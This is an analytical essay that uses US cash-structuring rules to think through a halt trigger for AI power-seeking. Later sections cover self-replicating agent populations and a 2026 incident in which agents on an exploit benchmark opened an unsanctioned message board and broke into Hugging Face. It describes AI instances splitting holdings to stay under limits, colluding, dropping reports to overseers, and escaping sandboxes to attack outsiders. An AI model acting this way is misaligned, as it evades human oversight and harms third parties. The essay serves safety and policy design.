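American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the 1970s, and for nearly as long some customers have split their cash to avoid the reports. The Treasury responded with a rule for adding small transactions together, and Congress later made it a crime to split them to avoid the reports. Anyone drafting a halt trigger can learn from how these rules failed. People evaded them by splitting their cash, and the government took money from people whose only offence, if any, was the splitting.

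### The $10,000 report and the crime of structuring

A bank must file a currency transaction report with the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. Only the bank has to file. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Treasury could have required customers to file too but chose not to. The bank must file even if it suspects nothing, so the report isn't an accusation.

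The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the government's online edition of its regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000, in or out, in one business day. Without this rule, a customer with $12,000 could avoid a report by making two deposits of $6,000. All of the bank's domestic branches count as one bank, and deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day.

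Customers can still avoid a report by spreading their cash over several days or banks. Prosecutors at first relied on a general law against concealing facts from the government, but some courts refused to apply it to splitting transactions. In 1986 Congress therefore created the offence of *structuring*, which means splitting cash transactions to evade a bank's duty to report them. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* requires this purpose, but the offence is otherwise very broad. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, explains that a person can commit it alone or with others, with any amount of cash, at one or more banks and on one or more days. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade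 reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

Someone can be liable for splitting up cash only if a bank would have had to report the whole sum. A Senate committee gave the example that someone may be liable for using $18,000 to buy two $9,000 bank checks at different banks to avoid a report. Someone who splits $2,000 into four lots of $500 is not liable, because no bank would have had to report the $2,000.

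Banks must also file suspicious activity reports, which depend on their judgment. A bank has to file one if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that someone designed them to evade a currency report. It normally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

### Nine deposits by three couriers

Suppose the owner of several car washes has $27,000 in cash and gives $9,000 to each of three couriers. Each courier makes three deposits of $3,000. Whether the bank adds the nine deposits together depends on where and when the couriers make them, and on what the bank knows.

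| How the couriers make the deposits | Largest total under the aggregation rule | Currency report? |
|---|---|---|
| All on Tuesday at one bank, which knows that the couriers act for the owner | $27,000 | Yes |
| At the same bank, but each courier makes one deposit a day from Tuesday to Thursday | $9,000 per day | No |
| All on Tuesday, but each courier uses a different bank | $9,000 per bank | No |
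| All on Tuesday at one bank, but into the couriers' own accounts, and the bank doesn't know about the owner | $9,000 per courier | No |

Spreading the deposits over a Friday night, a Saturday and a Sunday would not help the owner, because they would all count as Monday's.

If the owner chose any of the unreported arrangements to avoid a report, he has committed structuring, even if all the money came from washing cars. If he spread the deposits over three days because he collects the cash from his car washes on different days, he has committed no offence, although the bank statements would look the same. A bank that receives $27,000 over three days might notice the pattern and file a suspicious activity report. If each courier uses a different bank, each bank receives $9,000 from one person, which is above the $5,000 minimum for such a report but gives the bank little reason for suspicion.

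The condition that the bank must know can be hard to apply. FinCEN considered a customer who gave cash to two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. FinCEN began its answer with the rule that an institution must file when it knows about both transactions, which suggests that the company can't rely on its agents' ignorance.

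It can also be unclear who a transaction is for. FinCEN considered a Mr. Smith, the main owner of three separately incorporated businesses, who paid all their employees out of one account. It wrote that whether to add the businesses' cash together depended on all the facts and circumstances. So the government has no simple formula for deciding whose money to add up, even when every party has a name and a tax number.

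### Waldemar Ratzlaf's gambling debt

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino, which gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a bank's check without a report. It then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He bought $9,500 checks, each from a different bank, and used them to pay $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife each tried to buy a check, but cancelled when the bank told them it would have to file a report. A few weeks later, Ratzlaf gave cash to three other people to buy more checks for him.

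A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring. The trial judge had told the jurors that to convict, they had to find that he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to evade it, but not that he knew splitting the cash was illegal. Nearly all the appeals courts that had considered the question agreed with the judge; according to the Justice Department, the first to disagree did so in 1993. In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that this required proof that Ratzlaf knew his conduct was unlawful.

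Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, argued that people can have fairly innocent reasons to split cash. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the chance of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars. People also legally split payments to avoid taxes, for example by giving a relative $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day. Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that a person with a genuine business reason for frequent deposits isn't structuring. He thought the tax examples were irrelevant, because tax law allows for some avoidance, whereas someone who evades a cash report deprives the government of the information the report is meant to provide.

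Congress took the dissenters' side later that year by giving the structuring section its own penalty clause, which leaves out the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that a defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and intended to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was a crime. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, describes the change as removing "willfully" from the structuring section, but the word had been in a separate section on penalties.

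Blackmun's point about information also applies to a halt trigger. A group that splits its holdings to stay under a limit hides from regulators the total that the trigger depends on, so it makes sense to treat deliberate splitting as serious even when the amounts are modest.

### What enforcement cost people with lawful money

The government can seize money involved in structuring without first charging anyone with a crime. TIGTA reviewed a random sample of such seizures by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. It could establish where the money came from in 278 investigations. In 252 of these (91 percent), it found no evidence that the money came from crime or that its owners had used it for any illegal activity besides the alleged structuring. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

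Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations. Agents generally seized the money based on the pattern of transactions and interviewed the owner afterwards. In 54 investigations the owner had a realistic explanation, but in 43 of those the reviewers found no evidence that the IRS had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners pursued her case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed too late.

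The agencies involved also stood to gain from structuring seizures, which led to $57.5 million in forfeitures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015. Of that, $25.3 million was due to go to state, local and other federal agencies.

In October 2014, shortly before *The New York Times* reported on the seizures, the IRS adopted a policy of not seizing lawful money for structuring alone unless the circumstances were exceptional. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring, already declining, fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. In April 2017, members of Congress from both parties reintroduced a bill to write such a restriction on the IRS into law (Money Laundering News, 2017), and Congress enacted one in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. Structuring lawful money is still a crime.

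Under FinCEN's guidance of October 2025, a series of deposits at or near $10,000 is not enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report. The bank also needs some reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid a currency report. The guidance doesn't change the law, and banks may still use automated monitoring.

The government may soon relax the amounts as well. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that lawmakers pressed FinCEN's director in July 2026 to raise the $10,000 threshold, which dates from 1970. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that his department was working on increases that would take account of how long a bank has known its customer, but the threshold was still $10,000 then, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. A halt trigger written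 into a treaty could also go out of date, and probably much sooner, since the budgets people give AI agents are likely to grow faster than prices.

### Persons, couriers and days for AI agents

Each element of the cash rules has a rough equivalent for AI agents.

| Cash rules | Nearest equivalent for AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The person on whose behalf someone pays in cash | The principal | The instances may have taken things that no principal asked for |
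| A courier | A subagent | It may exist for only a few minutes |
| An account | A payment card, digital wallet or cloud account | Many instances can share one |
| One business day | The period over which acquisitions add up | Agents work at all hours, and some accumulate slowly |
| The bank's knowledge | What a payment company, cloud company or developer knows | Each of them sees only some of the instances |
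| The purpose of evading a report | A purpose that shows in instructions, messages or behaviour | Ordinary software splits budgets too |

The one-day period used for currency reports needs the most adjustment, because those reports cover transactions, while a limit on holdings applies to the money an instance has. Suppose an instance acquires $9,000 on each of three days, so that no single day's total exceeds $10,000. If it keeps the money, it has $18,000 by the second day, and a $10,000 limit on holdings catches it without any rule about days. If it spends each $9,000 on computing power the same evening, its balance never exceeds $9,000, and only a rule that adds up acquisitions over time would catch it.

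A window of one day would usually be too short for that purpose. The 1,000 unauthorised chip rentals of $200 each took place over three months, at about $2,200 a day. A $10,000 daily limit would miss them, but the same limit over 90 days would catch them, because they total $200,000. Longer windows also include more ordinary spending, which is another reason to exclude spending that a principal has authorised. If that spending counted, a purchasing agent that spends $5,000 a day would exceed a $10,000 limit on the third day.

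### Cheap copies and partial views

Ratzlaf needed eight checks from eight banks to cover the $76,000, and at $9,500 each he would have needed 17 to cover the whole debt. Every trip took time, and each of his three helpers could have testified against him. People who split cash therefore have a reason to make each transaction as large as they dare, which is why a run of deposits just under $10,000 looks suspicious.

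A group of AI instances would have little need to keep holdings near the $10,000 limit. If an extra instance costs about $5, as in the earlier splitting example, the group could divide $160,000 into 320 lots of $500 for about $1,600, or 1 percent of the money. Investigators who searched for holdings just below the limit would find nothing. They might detect the group from the instances' messages to each other, since software can leave a more complete record than three people with envelopes of cash, but only if somebody keeps the logs and can read them.

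Somebody would also have to put the records together. None of Ratzlaf's banks could see the checks he bought elsewhere. Under the cash rules, every bank sends reports to the Treasury, where teams from federal, state and local agencies can search them for patterns no single bank would notice. No comparable office collects reports of small acquisitions by AI instances. A payment company may see an instance's card, a cloud company its computing and a developer its conversations, but none of them necessarily knows that the others are dealing with the same instance.

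A trigger that counted only the power-seeking each company knew about would also reward companies for not looking for it. The banking rules reduce that incentive by treating all branches as one bank and requiring banks to monitor for suspicious activity. A halt trigger would also need a duty to monitor, particularly because a developer whose training would stop has a much stronger reason to remain ignorant than a bank that only has to file a report.

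### Engineering and evasion

The purchasing department that gives 100 subagents $8,000 each is as innocent as the owner whose car washes empty their tills on different days. But the aggregation rule for cash applies whatever the customer's motive. If the subagents' $800,000 were cash deposited at one bank on one day, and the bank knew it all came from the department, the bank would have to add it up even if nobody accused the department of anything. An innocent motive is therefore a weak argument against adding up holdings, though a good one against punishing people for splitting them.

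Purpose matters when a trigger treats deliberate evasion more severely, and the IRS seizures show that amounts alone are unreliable evidence of purpose. Investigators may be able to test an AI agent's purpose in a way nobody could test Ratzlaf's, by giving the same model the same task many times and telling it in some runs that the limit is $10,000 and in others that it is $20,000. If its subagents' budgets rise from about $9,500 to about $19,500, the limit is very probably influencing how it splits the money. If they stay at $8,000 under both limits, the split probably has another cause.

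A model that recognises the experiment as a test may behave differently in it, and the original conditions may be impossible to recreate. The intent to evade may also be that of a principal who wrote the splitting into the agent's instructions. The threat of prison could then deter the principal, much as it deters a cash smuggler, but there is little reason to expect it to deter an instance. A ban on evasion would have to bind the people who build and run AI agents. When no person intended the evasion, the evasion would be useful mainly as evidence about the model.

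### The missing legal person

Banks usually know who their customer is. When the customer is a company, they must identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it and one person with significant responsibility for running it. The National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* reports that a November 2026 proposal would keep both requirements. Splitting ownership can defeat the first, since a company with five equal owners has nobody at 25 percent, but the bank must still identify a person who runs the company. That person's date of birth, address and official identification number stay the same from one bank to the next.

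AI instances have no such fixed identity. When they do what a principal asked, a regulator can treat the principal as the person and add up everything the instances hold on that principal's behalf. This would work for the purchasing department, and it would count the shopping assistants of 1,000 unrelated households separately.

The comparison fails for the unauthorised chip rentals, which are closer to what a power-seeking trigger is meant to catch. The rentals count as 1,000 totals of $200 if each instance acted for the business that employed it, but as one total of $200,000 if the instances acted for a group of their own. The cash rules can't determine which description is right, because they only work when every courier acts for a person or company that the law already recognises.

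### A form or a halt

A mistaken currency report takes up some of a bank's staff time and puts a record about a lawful customer in a government database. Even that burden is enough to make lawmakers want a higher threshold. But because each mistake does little harm, the government can collect reports without first knowing anyone's purpose, and accept a great many on innocent transactions to have a record of the few that matter.

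A halt to frontier training would cost developers enormous sums and delay any benefits from the next models. Letting a total trigger a halt directly would repeat the mistake of the IRS seizures, in which agents took severe action on evidence that justified only an inquiry. The 91 percent figure doesn't measure how often AI agents would set off a trigger innocently. But the reason behind it may well apply to them, because the pattern IRS agents looked for was common among people who handled cash for a living, just as splitting budgets is common among AI agents doing ordinary work. Enforcers could also have interests of their own if a halt hurt one country's developers more than another's.

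The argument for accepting false alarms is much stronger for a short pause to investigate than for an indefinite stop. Someone who thinks that AI systems could permanently take control from people may find a few needless halts acceptable, and that would be reasonable if a halt lasted two weeks. But an agreement lasts only while its parties keep agreeing to it, and several long halts over purchasing software would give them good reason to leave.

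Speed is a separate difficulty. A bank has at least 30 days to report suspicious activity, whereas the AIs in the story of the home network finished their work in about twenty minutes and vanished. A report a month later could still help investigators if someone had preserved the logs, but it could not stop the instances from using what they had acquired.

### Which parts a halt trigger could borrow

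The most useful practice to borrow from the cash rules is adding up small amounts without having to prove a bad motive. But the rules' concept of a "person" is too simple to determine which instances a halt trigger should count together. The trigger would also have to define the total as what the instances actually hold, rather than what one company knows they hold, although companies could still have a duty to report their part.

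A time window carries over to acquisitions, and a related rule shows how to keep people from exploiting it. Travellers must report taking more than $10,000 in cash into or out of the United States "at one time." The eCFR defines this as one calendar day, or any number of days if the purpose is to evade the report. Someone who carries $9,000 across the border on each of three days is therefore treated as moving $27,000 at one time if he spread out the trips to avoid reporting the cash, but not if he made three trips for other reasons.

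A trigger could work in the same way. It might normally add up a group's unauthorised acquisitions over 90 days, but drop the time limit if there were good evidence that the group had spaced them out to stay below the threshold. If the threshold were $100,000, a group that acquired $90,000 in each of four successive 90-day periods would never reach it under the normal rule. With evidence of evasion, the group's total would be $360,000.

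The ban on evasion should be separate from the rule on totals, just as the ban on structuring is separate from the requirement to report large cash transactions, because a regulator might discover deliberate splitting while knowing of only some of the instances involved. A developer might find messages in which 20 instances, with only $4,000 between them, agree to keep their purchases small so that nobody notices. That amount alone is too small to justify a halt, but a rule against evasion could require the developer to report the messages, preserve the logs and search for other members of the group.

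## When many small holdings combine into control

Suppose 20 instances have $4,000 between them, and each also holds one of the 20 keys to a digital wallet containing $50 million. Any 11 keys together can release the money, so ten cooperating instances could release none of it, and an eleventh would give the group all $50 million. A trigger that added up only the money in the instances' own accounts would show $4,000 until that point. Adding up holdings assumes that each one contributes the same amount to the group's power regardless of what the others hold, which isn't true of many holdings.

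### Votes, shared knowledge and separate ends

Shareholder votes have a threshold too. If 800 instances each vote 0.06 percent of a company's shares, together they have 48 percent and can lose every contested vote. A thousand such instances have 60 percent, which is usually enough to choose the board. Computing power sometimes has a threshold as well. On Bitcoin's network, a group with more than half the computing power can rewrite recent payments and spend the same coins twice, while a group with a tenth of it would almost always fail. For such holdings, a limit on the group's share of the whole is more useful than a limit in dollars or chip-hours. The limit has to be well below one half, because a group with 48 percent may need only one more purchase to gain control.

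Other holdings become more valuable when instances pool them. Suppose one instance knows a way into a company's network but can't open any files there, while another knows a flaw that exposes the files to anyone inside. Neither can read the files alone, but together they can. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of flaws. Ten flaws make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, although most pairs would be useless. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, note that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack used a message board to share what they had discovered about vulnerabilities.

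Skills can combine as well. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which is general alone. Testing any one of those agents would not reveal it, just as searching one instance's accounts would not reveal the wallet.

Adding up agents' holdings can also overstate the danger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents that collude can direct all their holdings to one end, but agents in conflict may use theirs against each other, and agents that share a goal may waste theirs through poor coordination.

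Large populations of agents may be especially bad at combining their holdings when the agents serve different people. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated games in which agents had either selfish or collective instructions, and the more successful instructions spread over many generations. In groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate every game, and the groups did poorly. In groups of four, collective instructions remained common in two of the games. These results are some reason to expect that 1,000 households' shopping assistants would not pool the $2 million they hold in total. They are a much weaker reason to expect division among subagents, which start with a common task.

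Holdings can fail together even if they never combine on purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models. If 300 hospitals used one model to schedule staff, a single fault could disrupt all of them on the same day, even if the instances never exchanged a message. That would be dangerous, but it would not be power-seeking, and a trigger for power-seeking should not count it. They also write a schematic formula for how an autonomous system could become catastrophic, and warn that its plus signs "denote a combination of properties, not numerical addition."

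### How a group could outgrow its losses

Instances can also use what they hold to start or recruit more instances. Crawley and Tanaka model when a population that does this would grow and when it would die out. They define a member as any active AI system that can help add others. An orchestrating instance and its subagents count as one member if they act as one system, so the eighteen instances that worked on the home network would probably be a single member.

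In the simplest version of the model, members work alone. During each interval of length τ, each of the N members tries to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ members on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because someone shuts them down or their computing budget runs out. The population then changes at the rate

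τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

If κ = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and q = 0.10, a population of 16 adds an average of 0.8 members per interval and loses 1.6, while a population of 1,600 adds an average of 80 and loses 160. Both shrink by 5 percent per interval, so size doesn't affect the rate. The population grows only if q is above μ/κ, which is 0.20 here. Enough tests on single members would show whether q is above that threshold.

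With collaboration, all N members work on one joint attempt. It succeeds with probability p(N), which depends on the size of the group, and a success adds κN members:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The break-even probability, p_crit, is still μ/κ, but a group can now reach it by getting larger.

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the task of adding members as a search through a branching series of steps. Searching one step deeper multiplies the work by B, the average number of branches. They assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved, at a rate ρ. They also assume that members divide up the search and share what they find, so useful work is proportional to N. Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of the group's size, and the chance of failure falls as a power of it:

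p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is a tested group size, and p_ref is the success rate at that size. The exponent β = ρ/ln B, called the collaboration gain, measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

The *critical population* is the number of cooperating members above which a population gains members faster than it loses them. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives

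N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents. At 16, joint attempts succeed 10 percent of the time, the break-even rate is 20 percent, and β is 0.035. The ratio in the brackets is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, so the critical population is 16 × 28.9, or about 463.

At this β, p(N) grows slowly. Doubling the group from 16 to 32 raises its success rate from 10 to about 12 percent, and reaching 20 percent takes nearly five doublings. With the same κ and μ as before, a group of 1,000 succeeds about 22 percent of the time, so it adds about 111 members per interval on average and loses 100. Its members are no more capable than the 16 in the laboratory, whose population would have died out.

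Populations of some species shrink when they are below a certain size and grow when they are above it, because their members help each other survive. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone.

### Small changes in the inputs

Crawley and Tanaka offer their model as a way to think about the problem, not as a precise prediction. Its inputs are invented, so 463 is not comparable with the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack. Varying the inputs is still useful because it shows how precisely someone would have to measure them.

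| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | about 463 |
| The group of 16 succeeds 12 percent of the time instead of 10 | about 244 |
| β is 0.07 instead of 0.035 | about 86 |
| Both of these changes | about 62 |
| The population loses 12.5 percent of its members per interval instead of 10 | about 2,930 |

The critical population is sensitive to the ratio in the brackets because the exponent 1/β is large, about 29 in the original example. A 1 percent increase in the ratio raises the critical population by a third. Suppose the laboratory makes 100 attempts with 16 agents and 10 succeed. The true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 5.5 to 17.4 percent. The critical population would be about 1,850 at the lower rate and about 40 at the higher one, even if the laboratory knew the other inputs exactly.

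The critical population is a poor number to write into a treaty because a more capable model lowers it and better defences raise it, so the figure could be wrong within months. But the example also gives a reason to halt training that doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the next model would raise the success rate at 16 from 10 to 12 percent, a halt would keep a group of 300 below the critical population, though it wouldn't stop a group of 500, which would already be growing.

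The table also shows that strengthening defences only enough to raise losses from 10 to 12.5 percent multiplies the critical population by more than six. A payment company that finds and closes a few more stolen accounts each week might therefore have a disproportionately large effect, provided that real groups gain as little from collaboration as the one in the example.

### Assumptions that make growth easier or harder

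The most generous assumption is that a successful attempt adds members in proportion to the existing group. This could be true if breaking through one barrier lets every member set up new members behind it. A success might instead give access to a fixed number of machines. If each success added eight members whatever the group's size, a group of 463 would on average gain 1.6 members per interval and lose 46. Groups of 16 or more would not grow on average.

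Crawley and Tanaka also assume that computing power, credentials and AI systems to recruit don't run short. They say that κ should fall as N grows if these do become scarce. Scarcity could set a ceiling well above the critical population, so a group would grow for a while and then stop. It could also make members compete. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) examines agents that decide independently whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. When the resource was scarce, using different models and letting agents learn by reinforcement made dangerous overloads more common. The agents in the growth model cooperate, so they might share scarce resources better.

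A constant loss rate is also doubtful, since 1,000 agents send more messages and use more stolen accounts than 16 do, giving investigators more to find. In the example, doubling the group from 16 adds just under 1.1 percentage points to its expected growth per interval, and later doublings add less. If the loss rate rose by 1.1 points with each doubling, the group would never catch up, however large it became. Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending the model by letting μ vary with N.

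The error could go the other way if larger groups work faster. Suppose defenders find 10 percent of the members every three days, and a joint attempt takes three days. If better division of labour cut the attempt to one day with the same chance of success, the group would lose about 3.5 percent of its members per attempt. The break-even success rate would fall from 20 percent to about 7 percent, and the group of 16 would already be growing.

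The growth equation can also mislead because it tracks the expected number of members, while each joint attempt succeeds or fails for everybody. With the values above, a group of 1,000 grows to 1,400 if its attempt succeeds and shrinks to 900 if it fails. At a 22 percent success rate, one should expect about two successes in nine attempts, which would leave the group with about 940 members. The average over many such groups still rises because a few lucky ones grow very large. So a group just above the critical population would more often shrink than grow, but the few that grow still matter if one large group is enough to cause a catastrophe.

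Finally, useful work may not grow as fast as the number of members. Crawley and Tanaka try several alternatives with the other inputs unchanged. If work grows only as N^0.72, because members duplicate each other's searches, the critical population rises from 463 to about 1,714. If a bottleneck makes work level off at a scale of 1,500 members, the critical population is about 550, and β must also be above about 0.026 or every population declines. If members get in each other's way so badly that total work starts to fall beyond 1,500 members, only groups of between about 761 and 2,610 grow, though a group that could leave its surplus members idle would avoid this upper limit.

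### What a single system can do

This kind of growth can't start unless agents can add members. RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland, Pencharz and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of the component skills of self-replication. It concluded that the five frontier models tested did not pose a credible threat of replicating on their own, but could do many parts of the task. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 kinds of task. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

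A year later, Air, Reworr, Kotov and colleagues (2026) reported both abilities together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Crawley and Tanaka cite that paper to support the possibility that agents could break into other people's computers and run openly available models there.

A population needs more than one successful copy, as Crawley and Tanaka stress. If it loses 10 percent of its members per interval, a member lasts ten intervals on average and must add at least one other in that time to replace itself. At a 10 percent success rate and κ = 0.5, it adds half a member. A laboratory replication test can show that adding members is possible, and repeated trials can estimate how often attempts succeed, but neither can show how quickly banks, cloud companies and security teams would remove the copies in the outside world.

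### Tests with more agents

The best public evidence on larger groups comes from other tasks. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked groups of agents to rebuild existing software from scratch in six hours without internet access. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and received the same instructions. No instance directed the others, so the agents chose what to work on, shared findings and merged their work themselves. The researchers used the five hardest tasks in a benchmark of 200 and measured the share of tests each rebuilt program passed.

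| Agents | Mean over five tasks | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | Not tested | 55.06% |

On pandoc, a document converter, each doubling of the number of agents up to 128 raised the share of tests passed by about 2.4 percentage points, and each doubling from 128 to 1,024 raised it by about 1.4. If one treats the share of failed tests as a chance of failure, β is about 0.061 up to 128 agents and 0.042 from 128 to 1,024. Both are close to the 0.035 in Crawley and Tanaka's example, but this may be a coincidence. Passing 55 percent of the tests is partial success at one task, whereas an attempt to gain access to a computer may be worthless unless every step works.

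The larger groups were also quicker. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests at the 30-minute check, while groups of 32 and 8 first did so at 60 and 90 minutes. Larger groups were also harder to disrupt. At 1,024 agents, several workers took on the same specialised role, and some took over a piece of work after another worker's attempt failed. If a hostile group organised itself this way, shutting down a few members would do little to stop the rest.

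In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found that collaboration isn't always an advantage in much smaller teams. They trained one model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and gave the whole team a single reward. On difficult mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8 percent for one agent to 45.2 percent with up to four specialists, then fell to 39.0 percent with eight. On a test of professional work, the score rose steadily from 21.4 to 37.0 percent. On one coding benchmark, it fell from 48.3 to 41.6 percent, and in a simulated betting task the full team lost about 23 percent of its money while the single agent lost about 4 percent. Coordination took 12 percent of working time with one specialist and 30 percent with eight. Two other models did worse as teams on 12 of 16 benchmarks, possibly because they had not learned to use the team software.

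Much of the team's benefit came from extra computing rather than from collaboration. Zarov and colleagues ran a single agent until it had produced as much text as the full team. On the benchmarks where the team did better than one ordinary agent, this longer run recovered about four fifths of the combined gain. The team reached similar average scores to the longer run, but about three times sooner. This supports counting a group's total chip-hours as well as its members, because one instance with more time can do much of what nine instances can.

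The training also changed how agents treated people outside the team. In one scenario, agents could take control from a human committee, but none did in 300 runs. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector. Later, at most 7 percent of runs included such a report or a petition to the committee. Reports in a simulated cyberattack fell from 77 percent of runs to none, although the agents refused to take part. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, but they haven't tested this. A regulator can't count on some members of a large group to report the others.

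More agents can also add nothing. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that ran over a thousand agent sessions at once. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each chip, yet the chips were busy only 13 percent of the time. A restart with several technical changes let the system evaluate 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same chips. More agents would probably only have lengthened the queue, though the researchers hadn't tested that directly. A group trying to break into computers could face similar queues if its members had to share a few stolen accounts.

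### Sixteen agents tested and ten thousand deployed

Public data on groups of agents doing cyber tasks is scarce. OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to those results at five levels of reasoning effort and got β values from 0.025 to 0.069. In their example, changing β alone across that range would lower the critical population from about 1,780 to 88. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, β ranged from 0.113 to 0.328, which would give a critical population of about 45 to 23.

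These fits serve only to check that the curve isn't obviously wrong. Each fit has three data points, and OpenAI published neither the number of trials nor the margins of error. Neither benchmark requires agents to add members to a population, and nobody has published a measurement of β for that task.

Groups in actual use are already far larger. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents, running at once, that found the company's proof about the equations of fluid motion about 88 hours after the first agent started. Work on the whole problem involved 2.7 million messages. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem in about 50 hours. Researchers guided the effort by moving agents between problems and passing insights from one group to another. The result shows that a company can run 10,000 agents on one problem, but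 not that the proof needed that many, because, as Zarov and colleagues note, nobody tried a single agent for comparison.

A group of 10,000 agents is 625 times the size of the largest group in the published cyber tests. Crawley and Tanaka's alternatives show how little a test of 16 agents can establish about a group that large. In their example, a group that succeeds 10 percent of the time at 16 agents would succeed about 28 percent of the time at 10,000 if useful work kept growing in proportion to the group. The rate would be about 23 percent if work levelled off, and about 9 percent if members got in each other's way. Only the last is below the break-even rate of 20 percent. At 1, 4 and 16 agents, the three versions of the curve differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so no realistic number of trials at those sizes could distinguish them.

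Intermediate sizes would help only a little. At 500 to 700 agents, the three versions still differ by at most about 1.3 percentage points, so telling them apart would take thousands of attempts. At 10,000 agents, a few dozen attempts might be enough to tell 9 percent from 28. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At that price, a few dozen attempts could cost around $100 million, although a cyber task might need far less than 88 hours.

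## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face counted by agent and by group

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on something else took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorisation. The case is useful for checking a power-seeking trigger because investigators have published both what some individual agents did and what all of them achieved together.

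OpenAI wrote one account, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

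### From an impossible test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. On 7 and 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and some had enough budget to run for days. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

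On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up an unsanctioned message board, where agents could hold discussions, on an internal service that all the agents used. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 percent of them used the board.

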